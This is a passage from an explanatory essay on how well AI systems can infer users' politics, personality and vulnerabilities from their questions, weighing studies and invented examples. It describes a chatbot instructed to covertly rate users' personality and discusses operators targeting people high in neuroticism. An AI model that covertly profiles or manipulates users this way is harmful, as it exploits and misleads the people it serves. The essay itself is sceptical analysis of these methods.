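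Bas van Fraassen added in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a why-question also involves a contrast between what happened and what could have happened instead. Someone who asks why rents rose after the council capped them probably expected them to fall or stay the same. People rarely ask why about things that seem normal to them, so a system can sometimes infer what a questioner considered normal, even when the question doesn't mention it.

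A question's presupposition is weaker evidence of the asker's beliefs than it might seem. Robert Stalnaker, who did much to shape the modern theory of presupposition, distinguishes accepting a claim for the purposes of a conversation from believing it. A student who asks "Why did the League of Nations fail?" may have no opinion about the League and just need to write an essay. Even when the asker believes the presupposition, it usually concerns a fact rather than which side they support. A disappointed supporter of the League and a gleeful opponent can both ask why it failed.

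The wording of a negative question can reveal what the asker expects. Maribel Romero and Chung-hye Han argued in 2004 that "Doesn't John drink?" always conveys that the speaker believed, or at least expected, that John drinks, while "Does John not drink?" doesn't have to. By the same reasoning, "Isn't it true that the vaccine was rushed?" suggests that the writer expects a yes.

Robert Ladd noticed in 1981 that a negative question can express either a belief or a new doubt. "Isn't Jane coming too?" comes from someone who thinks Jane is coming and wants that confirmed. "Isn't Jane coming either?" comes from someone who used to think so and has just begun to doubt it. Without the last word, the two questions look identical. In speech, tone and the rest of the conversation would help to separate them. From one typed line, a system can infer roughly what the writer once expected, but it may not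 be able to tell whether they still expect it.

A person's choice of words can also reveal their attitudes. Gottlob Frege observed in the 1890s that replacing "dog" with "cur" leaves the thought the same but adds contempt. The contempt remains in a question such as "Did that cur bark all night?" Political terms often express attitudes in the same way. An American who asks how the "death tax" works is using the name Republicans tend to prefer, while Democrats mostly say "estate tax". The term is better evidence of the person's politics than the subject of the question is, but people also pick up terms from whatever they have just read. Someone who has just learned of the tax from a headline may not know it has another name.

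Finally, people reveal something by what they choose to ask. In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle says that a person who sincerely asks a question does not know the answer and wants it. (He treats exam questions as a separate kind.) A sincere question therefore shows a gap in the person's knowledge and suggests that the gap has started to matter to them. In a made-up example from the instructions Zaman and Garimella gave their model, a user asks what documents a first-time voter needs to register and how an adult gets a first driving licence. The expected answer is that the user is between 18 and 24. That is a sensible guess, but a fifty-year-old who has just become a citizen could ask both questions too.

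### Politics without political talk

Researchers have tested inferences about party allegiance more directly than inferences about any other belief. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether models could tell American Republicans from Democrats, including from what people wrote about subjects other than politics.

The first source was Debate.org, a site where people debated set motions. The team collected 22,265 arguments from 3,511 users who had named one of the two parties on their profiles. The second source was Reddit, where users do not declare a party. The team chose about 2,000 people who had commented in a conservative forum or a Democratic one and whose comments there had an average score of zero or higher. It labelled them by forum, discarded their comments in those two forums, and collected up to 100 of each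 person's recent comments from elsewhere. Five people who tried to guess the labels from samples of the comments were right 85% of the time on average, so the labels are reasonable but not perfect.

In the Reddit part of the study, a "text" is everything from one person's sample that appeared in one forum, so it may contain several comments. GPT-4o scored a macro F1 of 0.606 from a single text on a non-political subject, where chance is 0.5. To judge a whole person, the team took a majority vote of the model's most confident predictions from that person's texts, which raised the score to 0.799. On Debate.org, the same step raised it only from about 0.62 to 0.685. This may be partly because the debaters had about six texts each, while the Reddit users had about 23.

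The result most comparable to a single question is a score of 0.606, or roughly six correct answers in ten. The model's reported confidence was a partial guide to its accuracy. Its score was around 0.5 on the texts where it reported the lowest confidence and above 0.8 on those where it reported the highest. Most Reddit texts fell towards the low-confidence end.

Scores varied widely by topic. On Debate.org, the user-level score was 0.750 for debates about politics, 0.742 for religion, 0.698 for science and 0.687 for health, and it was lower for sport, music, fashion and films. Words associated with high-confidence predictions included "abortion", "climate", "tax", "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". One side used some of these words more than the other. Others, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", were about equally common on both sides, so the model must have relied on the surrounding text.

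This matters for questions because a question often gives little context for its key word. "At how many weeks can a scan show the sex?" and "Is abortion legal in Ohio at 14 weeks?" are both about pregnancy. The second contains one of the model's most telling words, but neither question shows how its writer votes.

The people in the study were also unusually easy to classify. They had announced a party or had commented in a partisan forum without the regulars voting them down, and everybody belonged to one side or the other. Suppose that of 100 questioners, 30 are Republicans, 30 are Democrats and 40 are neither. A model that must choose a party for everyone, and classifies 80% of the partisans correctly, gets 48 people right and assigns a party to the 40 who have none. A system that adjusted its answers to fit the inferred politics would do so wrongly for the other 52.

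### How rarely people say what they think

Unlike debate sites, chatbots do not exist for people to give opinions, and few conversations with them touch on politics. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used two language models to classify users' messages in 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. He counted elections, parties, courts, taxes, immigration and dealings with public offices as politics, yet only 3.9% of conversations had any political content. The true figure may be lower, because human coders disagreed with about a quarter of the main model's "political" labels in a test sample.

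Most of that content was practical. Of nearly 249,000 political messages, 65% asked for information or an explanation, 13% asked for help with writing, and 12% asked the system to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Opinion and argument made up 9%.

Zu also counted the conversations in which users expressed a political position of their own. There were 19,427, or 11.6% of the political conversations and about one in 220 of all conversations. The share was 8.2% in WildChat, where people used a free chatbot after agreeing that their conversations could become public, and nearly 28% in ShareChat, which contains conversations that users chose to share by link. People may give more opinions when they expect an audience, or they may be more likely to share conversations that contain opinions. Just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election, the share of American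 users' political conversations that contained a stance rose by 8.5 percentage points, with no clear change among users elsewhere.

These people were not a representative sample of chatbot users, and Zu had no survey of what they really believed. Under his deliberately cautious rules, praising or condemning fascism counts as a stance, but asking "what is fascism?" does not. A reader who also used presuppositions, negative questions and loaded words would find hints of users' views in more than 11.6% of political conversations. In one message that Zu reproduces in translation, a user writes of the American politician J. D. Vance that "it's hard to call him far-right, isn't it?" The user has plainly expressed a judgement, but a Democrat who cares about exact labels might make the same one.

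A system that answers one question at a time has even less evidence. In WildChat, politics came up in 2.6% of conversations with one user message and in 12.4% of those with eleven or more.

### Asking about a view and holding it

People ask more about things that concern them, so a question about a view can be a sign that the asker holds it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often people who hold the view ask the question than people who don't.

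Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 of 10,000 questioners want to abolish inheritance tax and 8,000 do not. In a given month, 3 in every 1,000 supporters of abolition and 2 in every 1,000 of the rest ask a system for the arguments in favour of it. Supporters are one and a half times as likely to ask, but they make up only 6 of the 22 people who do. A system that sees the question can therefore raise its estimate that the writer is a supporter only from 20% to 27%.

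Now suppose the question is "Why should the state rob my children when I die?", and that 10 in every 1,000 supporters write something like it, compared with 1 in every 1,000 of the others. That gives 20 supporters and 8 others, so the estimate rises to 71%. The subject is the same, but the wording raises the estimate because few people who don't hold the view would put it that way.

People ask neutral questions about views they do not hold for many reasons. They may have homework or a debate to prepare, write for a living, oppose the view and want to know the arguments they will face, or have a relative who holds it. Many of the political requests in Zu's data were for help with drafting or with documents, and documents often contain someone else's words.

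A study can easily assume by accident that people's questions are about themselves. Zaman and Garimella report that 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages they collected contained personal information. The model that classified the messages was instructed to assume that whatever users ask about is about them, unless they clearly say otherwise. This assumption is reasonable for flagging messages that might need protection, but not for learning about users, since it would treat a criminology student's questions about crime as signs of the student's own involvement in crime.

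### Five questions from one person

Here are five invented questions. The system knows that one person typed all of them, and nothing else.

> 1. If my son moves back in, do I lose the single person discount on my council tax?
> 2. What's the cheapest way to get from Leeds to Hull before 8 on a weekday?
> 3. Why did the low-traffic neighbourhood fail?
> 4. Isn't it true that heat pumps don't work in old houses?
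> 5. What are the arguments for abolishing inheritance tax?

The grades below are rough judgements on the confidence scale in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, where 0.9 or more means very clear.

**The council tax question** reveals the most, though it contains no opinion. The mention of council tax indicates that the writer lives in Britain. The word "back" indicates that the writer's son used to live in the home, and "the" discount indicates that the writer already gets it and so is probably the only adult there. These inferences all deserve a confidence of about 0.9. Children under 18 do not affect the discount, so the son is probably grown up and the writer is most likely forty or older, with a confidence of perhaps 0.8. Under *GraphProfiler*'s instructions, children's ages count as evidence of a parent's age. The question gives no clue to the writer's sex. These inferences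 could be wrong mainly because somebody else may be typing, such as a daughter asking on her father's behalf or an adviser copying out a client's question. In that case, nearly everything inferred may be true of the father or client rather than the person typing.

The journey suggests that the writer lives near Leeds, with a probability of about 0.6. They might instead be staying there for one night or planning a trip for the son. The early start could mean a job in Hull or a hospital appointment. "Cheapest" is only weak evidence of a low income, which should get a probability of 0.2 at most, since people with plenty of money also look for cheap train tickets. Similar clues led the model to wrong conclusions from Zaman and Garimella's search histories.

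A question about why a low-traffic neighbourhood (a scheme that keeps through traffic off residential streets) failed presupposes that it did. The probability that the writer believes this is about 0.7, since they may have taken the wording from a headline. The probability that the writer opposed the scheme is much lower, around 0.4, because people who had hoped it would work have at least as much reason to ask what went wrong.

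**The heat pump question** is worded to invite a yes, so the writer probably leans towards thinking that heat pumps are no good in old houses (probability about 0.6). But a person who was sure would have little reason to ask. Perhaps the writer is about to spend several thousand pounds on a heat pump and wants to know whether a neighbour who said this is right. The writer may also live in an old house (probability about 0.5).

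**The inheritance tax question** supports very few conclusions about the writer. It uses the tax's ordinary name and asks for arguments, which opponents of abolition might also want. It rates about 0.3 as evidence that the writer favours abolition, barely more than one would guess about a stranger. Someone with a house and a grown-up son may be asking because they have started thinking about wills.

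The five questions don't adequately support much of the profile a hasty reader might form, which is of a man in his sixties, short of money, on the political right and suspicious of green policies. Nothing in them indicates that the writer is a man, and almost nothing indicates a shortage of money. The political inference rests on the last three questions, which do seem to point the same way. Three weak signs can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, but these may have a single cause. For example, the writer might be about to chair a residents' meeting with traffic, heating and tax on the agenda. That would explain all three questions, which would then be no better evidence of the writer's own opinions than the agenda is.

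A system's inferences from these questions would depend heavily on its instructions. Under *GraphProfiler*'s rules, it should answer "Unknown" for income. The instructions in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* encourage a model to infer attributes from hints and list as many as it can, so the same five questions could easily produce a dozen entries. The son and the suspicion of heat pumps could appear on the same list, distinguished only by a decimal score.

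## How well can personality be read from questions?

The nurse's wish to avoid a row could come from temperament or from the situation. One request isn't enough to tell which, because personality traits persist for years and across many situations. Researchers usually check a guess about temperament against people's own answers to a questionnaire, so the quality of the questionnaire affects how accurate any method can appear.

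### Measuring the Big Five

Most research on reading personality from text uses the Big Five, a set of traits that everyone has to some degree. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers organisation and self-discipline, extraversion covers sociability and assertiveness, and agreeableness covers empathy and cooperation. Neuroticism is a tendency towards worry and unstable moods, and some researchers reverse it and call it emotional stability.

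In a typical questionnaire, people rate from 1 to 5 how well statements such as "is generally trusting" or "tends to be lazy" describe them. The analyst reverses the ratings for statements that count against a trait, as laziness does for conscientiousness, and averages the ratings for each trait. The BFI-2, a widely used questionnaire, has 60 statements, 12 for each trait, while the BFI-10 has two for each.

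Two statements make a rough measure, because a person may misread one or answer it in a bad mood. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people and not random error of this kind. If k statements about a trait correlate with one another at an average of c, then

reliability = k × c / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

If the answers to any two statements about a trait correlate at 0.4, an invented but plausible value, a questionnaire with two statements has a reliability of 0.57 and one with twelve has 0.89. No method can predict the random errors in those answers from a person's writing, so even one that measured everyone's true level of the trait perfectly would correlate with the questionnaire only at the square root of its reliability, which is 0.76 for two statements and 0.94 for twelve. A method whose estimates correlate at 0.30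 with the true levels would correlate at 0.23 with the short questionnaire and 0.28 with the long one.

Longer questionnaires don't remove errors that people make consistently. A disorganised man who considers himself organised gets a high score for conscientiousness, and a system that correctly infers from his questions that he is disorganised is marked wrong when its result is compared with his score. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of validation "inherently circular", since nobody can observe a person's true personality directly.

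### Word counts and trained models

Psychologists first approached the problem by counting kinds of words. Their standard program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), uses a dictionary to calculate what percentage of a text's words fall into categories such as first-person pronouns, negative emotions and family. Researchers then look for percentages that correlate with a trait. In essays, for example, people high in neuroticism tend to use "I" and "my" slightly more often.

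The same count can mislead when applied to questions. Four of the nurse's 33 words (12%) are "I'm", "I" or "my". That would be a high rate for an essay, but anyone asking for help with their own landlord has to use those words.

Later researchers collected social media posts or Facebook "likes" from people who had also filled in a personality questionnaire, had a program work out which words or likes best predicted the scores, and tested it on people whose data it had not seen. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports that a meta-analysis of such studies, by Azucar and colleagues, found correlations of 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for openness, 0.35 for conscientiousness, 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.29 for agreeableness. A second meta-analysis, by Marengo and Montag, found an average correlation of about 0.3. These figures cover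 several kinds of online trace, not just text.

A correlation of 0.3 amounts to about 60% accuracy in sorting people into two groups, and studies that sort people this way get similar results. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods from before large language models were usually right 55 to 65% of the time on a widely used collection of student essays, in which about half the writers counted as having each trait. The essays have a median length of 726 words, 22 times the length of the nurse's question.

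Language models then came close to these results without any training for the task. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook updates and asked for trait scores. These scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with the questionnaire scores. Piastra and Catellani's *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (2025) reports correlations of 0.24 to 0.29 on the student essays using GPT-4o, and of −0.05 to 0.28 on tweets from 294 people.

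### Fifteen messages to a chatbot

The students were writing down their thoughts, and the Facebook users were mostly addressing friends. To find out how much people reveal to a chatbot, Peters, Cerf and Matz recruited 600 Americans for *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), of whom 566 finished the study and passed its attention checks. Without knowing the study's purpose, each sent 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot and then completed the 60-statement BFI-2.

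The researchers gave the chatbot one of three instructions. The first was to hold a natural conversation while covertly rating the user's Big Five traits, the second was to get to know the user as if they had just met, and the third was only "You are a helpful assistant." They asked half the participants to talk to the chatbot as they would to a new acquaintance, and the other half to use it as they normally would something like ChatGPT. Afterwards GPT-4 read each transcript and rated the user from 1 to 5 on every trait. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

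Across the five traits and both halves of the sample, the mean correlation with the questionnaire was 0.443 when the chatbot probed for personality, 0.218 when it got acquainted and 0.117 when it only assisted. The results for the participants who used the chatbot in their normal way were:

| Trait | Chatbot probed | Chatbot got acquainted | Chatbot only assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
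| Conscientiousness | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Extraversion | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Neuroticism | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The setup in the right-hand column is the closest to an answering system, because the chatbot asked no personal questions and participants could ask for whatever they liked. At a correlation of 0.11, predictions put between 53 and 54 people in every 100 on the correct side of average, barely better than the 50 expected by chance.

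Each figure in the table comes from only about 90 people, so the ranking of the traits is not very reliable. For neuroticism in the last column, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.39. Openness was 0.02 in that column but 0.20 among participants who chatted with the same assistant as they would with a new acquaintance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between probing and assisting is much more reliable because it is large for every trait except agreeableness.

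The experiment could understate what an answering system would learn, because the participants had no real need for answers, and Peters and colleagues suggest that people who do might reveal more about their lives. It could also overstate it, because 15 messages is far more than most people send in one conversation.

The study also used an old model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and told it to reply only with whole numbers, which left it no room to reason. Peters and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound. A current model would probably get more out of the same transcripts, though it is hard to say how much more. The same version of GPT-4 reached 0.64 for neuroticism once the chatbot had asked about the right things, so it could interpret the evidence when there was some. Most of the shortfall in the last column is probably due to information missing from what people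 wrote, which a better model couldn't recover.

Participants didn't seem to mind the probing, and found those conversations about as natural and pleasant as the ones in which the chatbot was getting to know them. They rated the plain assistant highest for its answers and lowest for its questions. An operator who let a system ask a friendly question back could therefore learn much more about users without annoying them, though the system would then be interviewing people as well as answering them.

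A correlation doesn't reflect errors that shift everyone's score in the same direction. GPT-4 rated people about 1.5 points lower on neuroticism than they rated themselves, on a scale from 1 to 5. It could still rank them in roughly the right order, but an operator who took the scores at face value would conclude that very few people are prone to worry.

### What real ChatGPT histories gave away

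For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected 62,090 chats that 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain had held for their own reasons, about 93 per user. They gave the users a standard personality test, sorted the chats by topic, and trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, to choose among three classes for each trait.

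The classifier did better than random guessing for several combinations of trait and topic. Cögendez and colleagues single out extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline in relative terms. With three equally sized classes, the baseline would be 33% and the classifier's accuracy 48%, so it would still be wrong slightly more often than right.

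Press reports disagree about which traits were easiest to predict. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) gives a top accuracy of 61% and lists agreeableness and emotional stability as the easiest traits and conscientiousness as the hardest. *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism as the easiest, and adds that chats about religion helped to reveal conscientiousness. The two lists share a trait, since emotional stability is neuroticism reversed. The rest of the disagreement could come from the base rate. If 58% of the users belonged to the same class for agreeableness, an accuracy of 61% would be the highest in the study but only three points better than assigning every user to that class.

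The finding about topics is more useful for an answering system. People who discuss their relationships tend to describe how they behave with others, which is much of what a personality questionnaire covers, while someone who wants a recipe or a train time has no reason to. A system used mainly for practical questions would therefore receive few of the kinds of chats that revealed the most about personality.

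A newer model could improve on these results. RoBERTa-base dates from 2019, is tiny by current standards and can take in only about 512 tokens at once, so it can't readily connect a remark at the start of a long chat with one at the end. Sorting people into three classes also discards the differences within each class. A current model that read a person's whole history might detect that a user apologises in every request, or abandons every plan after a week. However, the classifier had learned from users whose test scores the researchers already had, an advantage GPT-4 lacked in the 15-message experiment.

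*ChatGPT 4 and personality prediction*, by Eslami, Cheetham and Valizadeh, reports a much smaller study of the same kind. GPT-4 rated the personalities of 36 people from what those people had typed into ChatGPT over 12 weeks. The correlation was 0.40 for neuroticism and between 0.03 and 0.20 for the other traits. With so few people, the true correlation for neuroticism could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1 to above 0.6.

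Neuroticism was nevertheless one of the easier traits to read in all three studies of people using chatbots, probably because people bring their worries to a chatbot, while an ordinary request reveals little about whether the writer enjoys parties. But a calm person in a bad month may also ask worried questions. The nurse, with a broken boiler and a baby on the way, would have reason to worry at any level of neuroticism.

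### Why richer text gives such different results

Interviews, diaries and guided conversations should give a model much more information than chatbot use does, but studies of them have produced even more conflicting results.

*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on interviews with 555 American adults, 518 of whom had complete scores on the ten-statement BFI-10. The interviews averaged 2,955 words and covered recent experiences, many of them stressful. The highest correlation between a model's scores and the BFI-10 scores for any trait was 0.25. One model produced almost the same trait scores when given the same interviews again, so averaging repeated runs would not have removed its errors.

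Matšenas and colleagues did considerably better with 33 people. Each participant had 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a model then scored their personality from all 20 together. Its scores correlated with those from a 50-statement questionnaire, from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. The sample is so small that the extraversion figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to nearly 0.8. Participants rated both the model's and the questionnaire's profiles about 4 out of 5 for accuracy on every trait, even agreeableness, where the two methods agreed least. These ratings are therefore weak evidence that either profile was right.

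The most favourable result comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). Seven commercial models scored people's personalities from either their spontaneous streams of thought or their daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with people's own ratings about as well as ratings by friends or relatives usually do, or better. More than 160 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*. That article suggests that AI may understand you better than your family does, but the study took its comparison figures from earlier research and did not ask the participants' friends or relatives for ratings.

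An experiment that did include people close to the participants had the opposite result. Di Cursi and colleagues describe work by Derner and others in which 155 Czechs each wrote four short letters, such as a complaint and an apology. The writers' partners and two outside raters all judged personality better than GPT-4, which rated people "high" far too often.

| Study | What people wrote or said | How the model scored it | Statements in the questionnaire | Correlation |
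|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues, chatbot only assisted | 15 messages | Instructions only | 60 | 0.12 on average |
| Eslami and colleagues | 12 weeks of ChatGPT use | Instructions only | 10 | 0.03 to 0.40 |
| Piastra and Catellani | 20-minute essay | Instructions only | Varied by year | 0.24 to 0.29 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interview of about 3,000 words | Instructions only | 10 | At most 0.25 |
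| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 guided conversations | Instructions only | 50 | 0.38 to 0.58 |

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked people to talk about. The 15-message experiment is the best evidence for this, because the correlation nearly quadrupled when the chatbot's instructions changed while the model, the questionnaire and the number of messages stayed the same. The 20 conversations also benefited from questions aimed at personality. Matšenas and colleagues wrote four opening questions for each trait, and one for extraversion is almost a questionnaire item, asking whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. The interviewers in the larger study asked about the previous day and how people had coped with difficult events, so the answers may reflect what had happened to people as much as their personalities.

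Length matters less than one might expect. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), an earlier version of the interview study, tested shortened transcripts. With the first 100 tokens, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens the best were about 0.22, and the full transcript did no better. The shortest extracts were about the length of a long question, so the result looks discouraging for reading personality from one. But the interviews opened with a neutral account of the previous day, so the first 100 tokens were probably also the least revealing. The streams of thought and diaries that Wright and colleagues used were also brief, and personality could still be inferred from them.

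Zhu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words from the transcripts before giving them to the models, which may have hurt the interview results. The standard list of such words includes "I", "do" and "not", so "I do not worry" becomes "worry".

That can't be the whole explanation, because in a follow-up with the same interviews, GPT-5 mini received the conversations intact and its scores were still weak. The follow-up, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), found that training made a far bigger difference. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on interviews and questionnaire scores from 80% of the participants and tested it on the other 20%. In the better of two runs, the correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments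 Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports the same pattern in a large set of written answers, where models that worked from instructions alone did worst.

A correlation of 0.72 with a questionnaire that has two statements per trait is suspiciously high, because it is close to the limit of 0.76 in the example above. The test group had only about 100 people, and the interviews came from five separate projects, on firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. If firefighters rate themselves as more conscientious than students do, a model can raise its score by identifying the firefighters, even if it can't distinguish one firefighter's personality from another's. It would still be predicting personality, but by inferring someone's job and applying the average for that job.

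More detailed instructions are a poor substitute for training. Di Cursi and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4, for yes-or-no judgements of personality from essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, whose median length was 25 words. Adding descriptions of each trait reduced the number of unusable replies but made the models more likely to find the trait in everyone. No combination of model and instructions was consistently reliable. Wright and colleagues had seven models answer a questionnaire as each person would, and averaging all the models' scores gave the best agreement. The averaging may have helped more than the role-play, since Zhu and colleagues also had models fill in the questionnaire, but one model at a time, and no statement correlated above 0.27.

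The choice of questionnaire explains only a little of the difference between the interviews and the guided conversations. With the invented figures above, correcting the best interview result for the unreliability of two statements raises it from 0.25 to 0.33, which is still below every correlation from the guided conversations.

Choosing what people write about seems to be the most effective way to raise accuracy, but an answering system can't do that. Its operator could, however, persuade a few thousand users to take a personality test and fine-tune a model on their questions and results. It isn't known how accurately a current model trained this way would judge other users' personalities. More conversations with the same person would also raise accuracy.

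### One person and a million people

With correlations this low, a system can tell very little about any individual. Suppose it rates someone's neuroticism above that of 84% of users. If its ratings correlate with the questionnaire at 0.11, the best estimate is that the person scores above 54% of users on the questionnaire, which is barely above average. Even at 0.44, the level the probing chatbot reached, the best estimate is only 67%. Nobody should decide whether to hire, treat or insure a person based on such weak estimates.

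An operator also can't easily tell which guesses are good. When the best models name the author of a text with high confidence, they are usually right. Piastra and Catellani found no such pattern for personality. GPT-4o's average confidence in its openness scores for Twitter users was 0.79 out of 1, but the correlation between those scores and the users' own was about zero.

A common argument is that an operator with many users doesn't need to be right about any particular one. Desmarais reports that the researchers who studied ChatGPT histories consider the risk to individuals quite small but see "major risks at large scale", such as political propaganda campaigns.

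If an operator wanted to reach the 100,000 people with the highest neuroticism among a million questioners, picking 100,000 at random would include 10,000 of them. If the scores follow a bell curve, picking the 100,000 with the highest inferred scores would include about 13,700 at a correlation of 0.11, and about 21,600 at 0.3. The inference takes little extra effort because the operator already has the questions, so even the 3,700 extra people at the lower correlation may be worth having. But at that correlation more than 86,000 of those selected would be the wrong people, and the operator's gain depends on how they respond and on how much a tailored answer achieves with the right ones.

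Large numbers are more helpful for comparing groups. An operator could average the inferred scores of 50,000 people who ask about debt and 50,000 who ask about holidays, and the random errors would nearly cancel out, but any consistent bias in the model would remain. In the 15-message experiment, GPT-4 underestimated men's neuroticism by about a quarter of a point more than women's, so a group with more men would seem calmer than it was.

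## Can questions show where a person is vulnerable?

An operator who wanted to influence the nurse with the broken boiler might find it more useful to know about the night shifts and the coming baby than to have a personality score. How useful these details are depends on the operator's goal, because a vulnerability is a condition that makes a particular kind of influence more likely to work on a person. An exhausted person may accept the first repair quote they are offered but be no more likely than anyone else to change their vote.

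Researchers often use "vulnerable" more broadly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people in distressing circumstances, such as a mental health crisis, a major life change or isolation, who may be easier to influence and less able to judge advice. For *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), professionals in health and finance invented vulnerable clients by combining debt or low income, isolation, chronic illness and poor access to resources. These are mostly the people whom bad advice would hurt most, but someone who is ill and in debt may still be very hard to persuade.

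Vulnerabilities also differ in how they show in a person's questions. Lasting dispositions, such as chronic loneliness or a constant need for reassurance, can show up in many questions over months. Passing states, such as grief, fear or exhaustion, may end before the person asks anything else, but people often mention them. A gap in knowledge usually shows in the question itself. Someone who asks "Do I have to pay the agent £200 to renew my tenancy?" probably doesn't know the rule, and might well pay if told yes.

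### Attachment anxiety in short messages

The most direct evidence on a lasting disposition comes from *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 168 people aged 18 to 25 who used ChatGPT often. A 12-statement questionnaire measured attachment anxiety (a fear of abandonment and a need for reassurance) and attachment avoidance (discomfort with closeness).

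People with higher attachment anxiety reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT (a standardised coefficient of 0.43, which can be read much like a correlation), more trust in its information (0.27) and more change in their own behaviour because of it (0.19). They were not reliably more worried about depending on it. People with higher attachment avoidance trusted ChatGPT somewhat less. Together, the anxiety and avoidance scores explained 13.5% of the variation in emotional engagement, 10.8% in trust and 4.6% in behaviour change, beyond what age, gender and frequency of use explained.

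These answers are weaker evidence of openness to influence than they may seem. The trust score came from a single statement about whether ChatGPT provides accurate information. The behaviour questions covered whether people had changed their writing style, approach to learning or professional communication. Nobody gave the participants advice and checked who followed it.

Wang and colleagues also had usable ChatGPT histories from 105 people. To avoid pasted homework and code, they kept only messages of fewer than 20 words, which left 19,930, or about 190 per person. They then averaged each person's word counts. Attachment anxiety correlated with emotional words (0.31), words such as "I" and "my" (0.28), and language about the future (0.28). They found no reliable correlations for attachment avoidance.

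The team concludes that people may reveal their attachment style through how they write, even when they ask for help with homework. But the averages combined homework questions with all other messages. Two researchers sorted 200 messages by hand and classed 13 of the 100 from highly anxious users as self-expression, compared with 7 of the 100 from highly avoidant users. One of the 13 was "i miss my ex and i can't sleep because of it". A few messages like that could account for much of the extra emotional language, and someone who sends only homework questions might reveal nothing about their attachment style.

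By a rough calculation, emotional wording would tell an operator little about a person's trust in ChatGPT. Emotional words and trust each correlated at about 0.3 with attachment anxiety. If that is their only connection, their correlation with each other is about 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Correcting for measurement error in the questionnaire, which had a reliability of 0.70, raises this to about 0.13. An operator who used emotional wording to guess whether a person trusts ChatGPT more than average would need nearly 200 messages from each person and would be right about 54 times in 100.

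### Illness in searches and chat histories

Search engines gave researchers an early chance to look for signs of illness in short queries. In 2016, John Paparrizos, Ryen White and Eric Horvitz used Bing logs to find people whose searches suggested they had just been diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. They then trained a model on the symptoms those people had searched for in earlier months. The model could identify 5 to 15% of them while wrongly flagging only 1 to 10 of every 100,000 other searchers. The team had no medical records, so they had to infer the diagnoses from searches too.

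Depression has less distinctive symptoms. Research on social media has linked it to frequent use of "I" and "my", and to absolute words such as "always" and "never". *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the same signs appear in chatbot use, using 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had completed the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. Of these people, 195 scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for at least moderate symptoms.

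| Average per person | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations that suggested loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| "I", "me", "my" and similar, per 1,000 words | 25.3 | 30.8 |
| Absolute words per 1,000 words | 3.7 | 4.3 |

All these differences are statistically reliable, but none would help much in assessing a particular person. Even in the group with more symptoms, nearly 98% of conversations did not suggest loneliness. Late-night use has many causes. Sehgal and colleagues list shift work among them, so judging by late-night use would make a nurse who works nights look depressed.

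The team's best classifier, which used categories of words in the users' messages, had an AUROC of 0.591. Given one person above the threshold and one below, it would score the first higher 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At its usual setting, it found about 95 of the 195 people above the threshold (a recall of 0.487) and wrongly flagged about 184 of the other 571. About a third of its flags were right (a precision of 0.341), compared with about a quarter if it had flagged people at random. Sehgal and colleagues judge this too weak for screening.

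Their classifier counted words and could not interpret what people said. A current language model might do better with the same histories, but it would still have little recent material. The median person had seven conversations in the two weeks before the survey, the period the PHQ-8 covers, and about one in six had none.

### Visible events and private feelings

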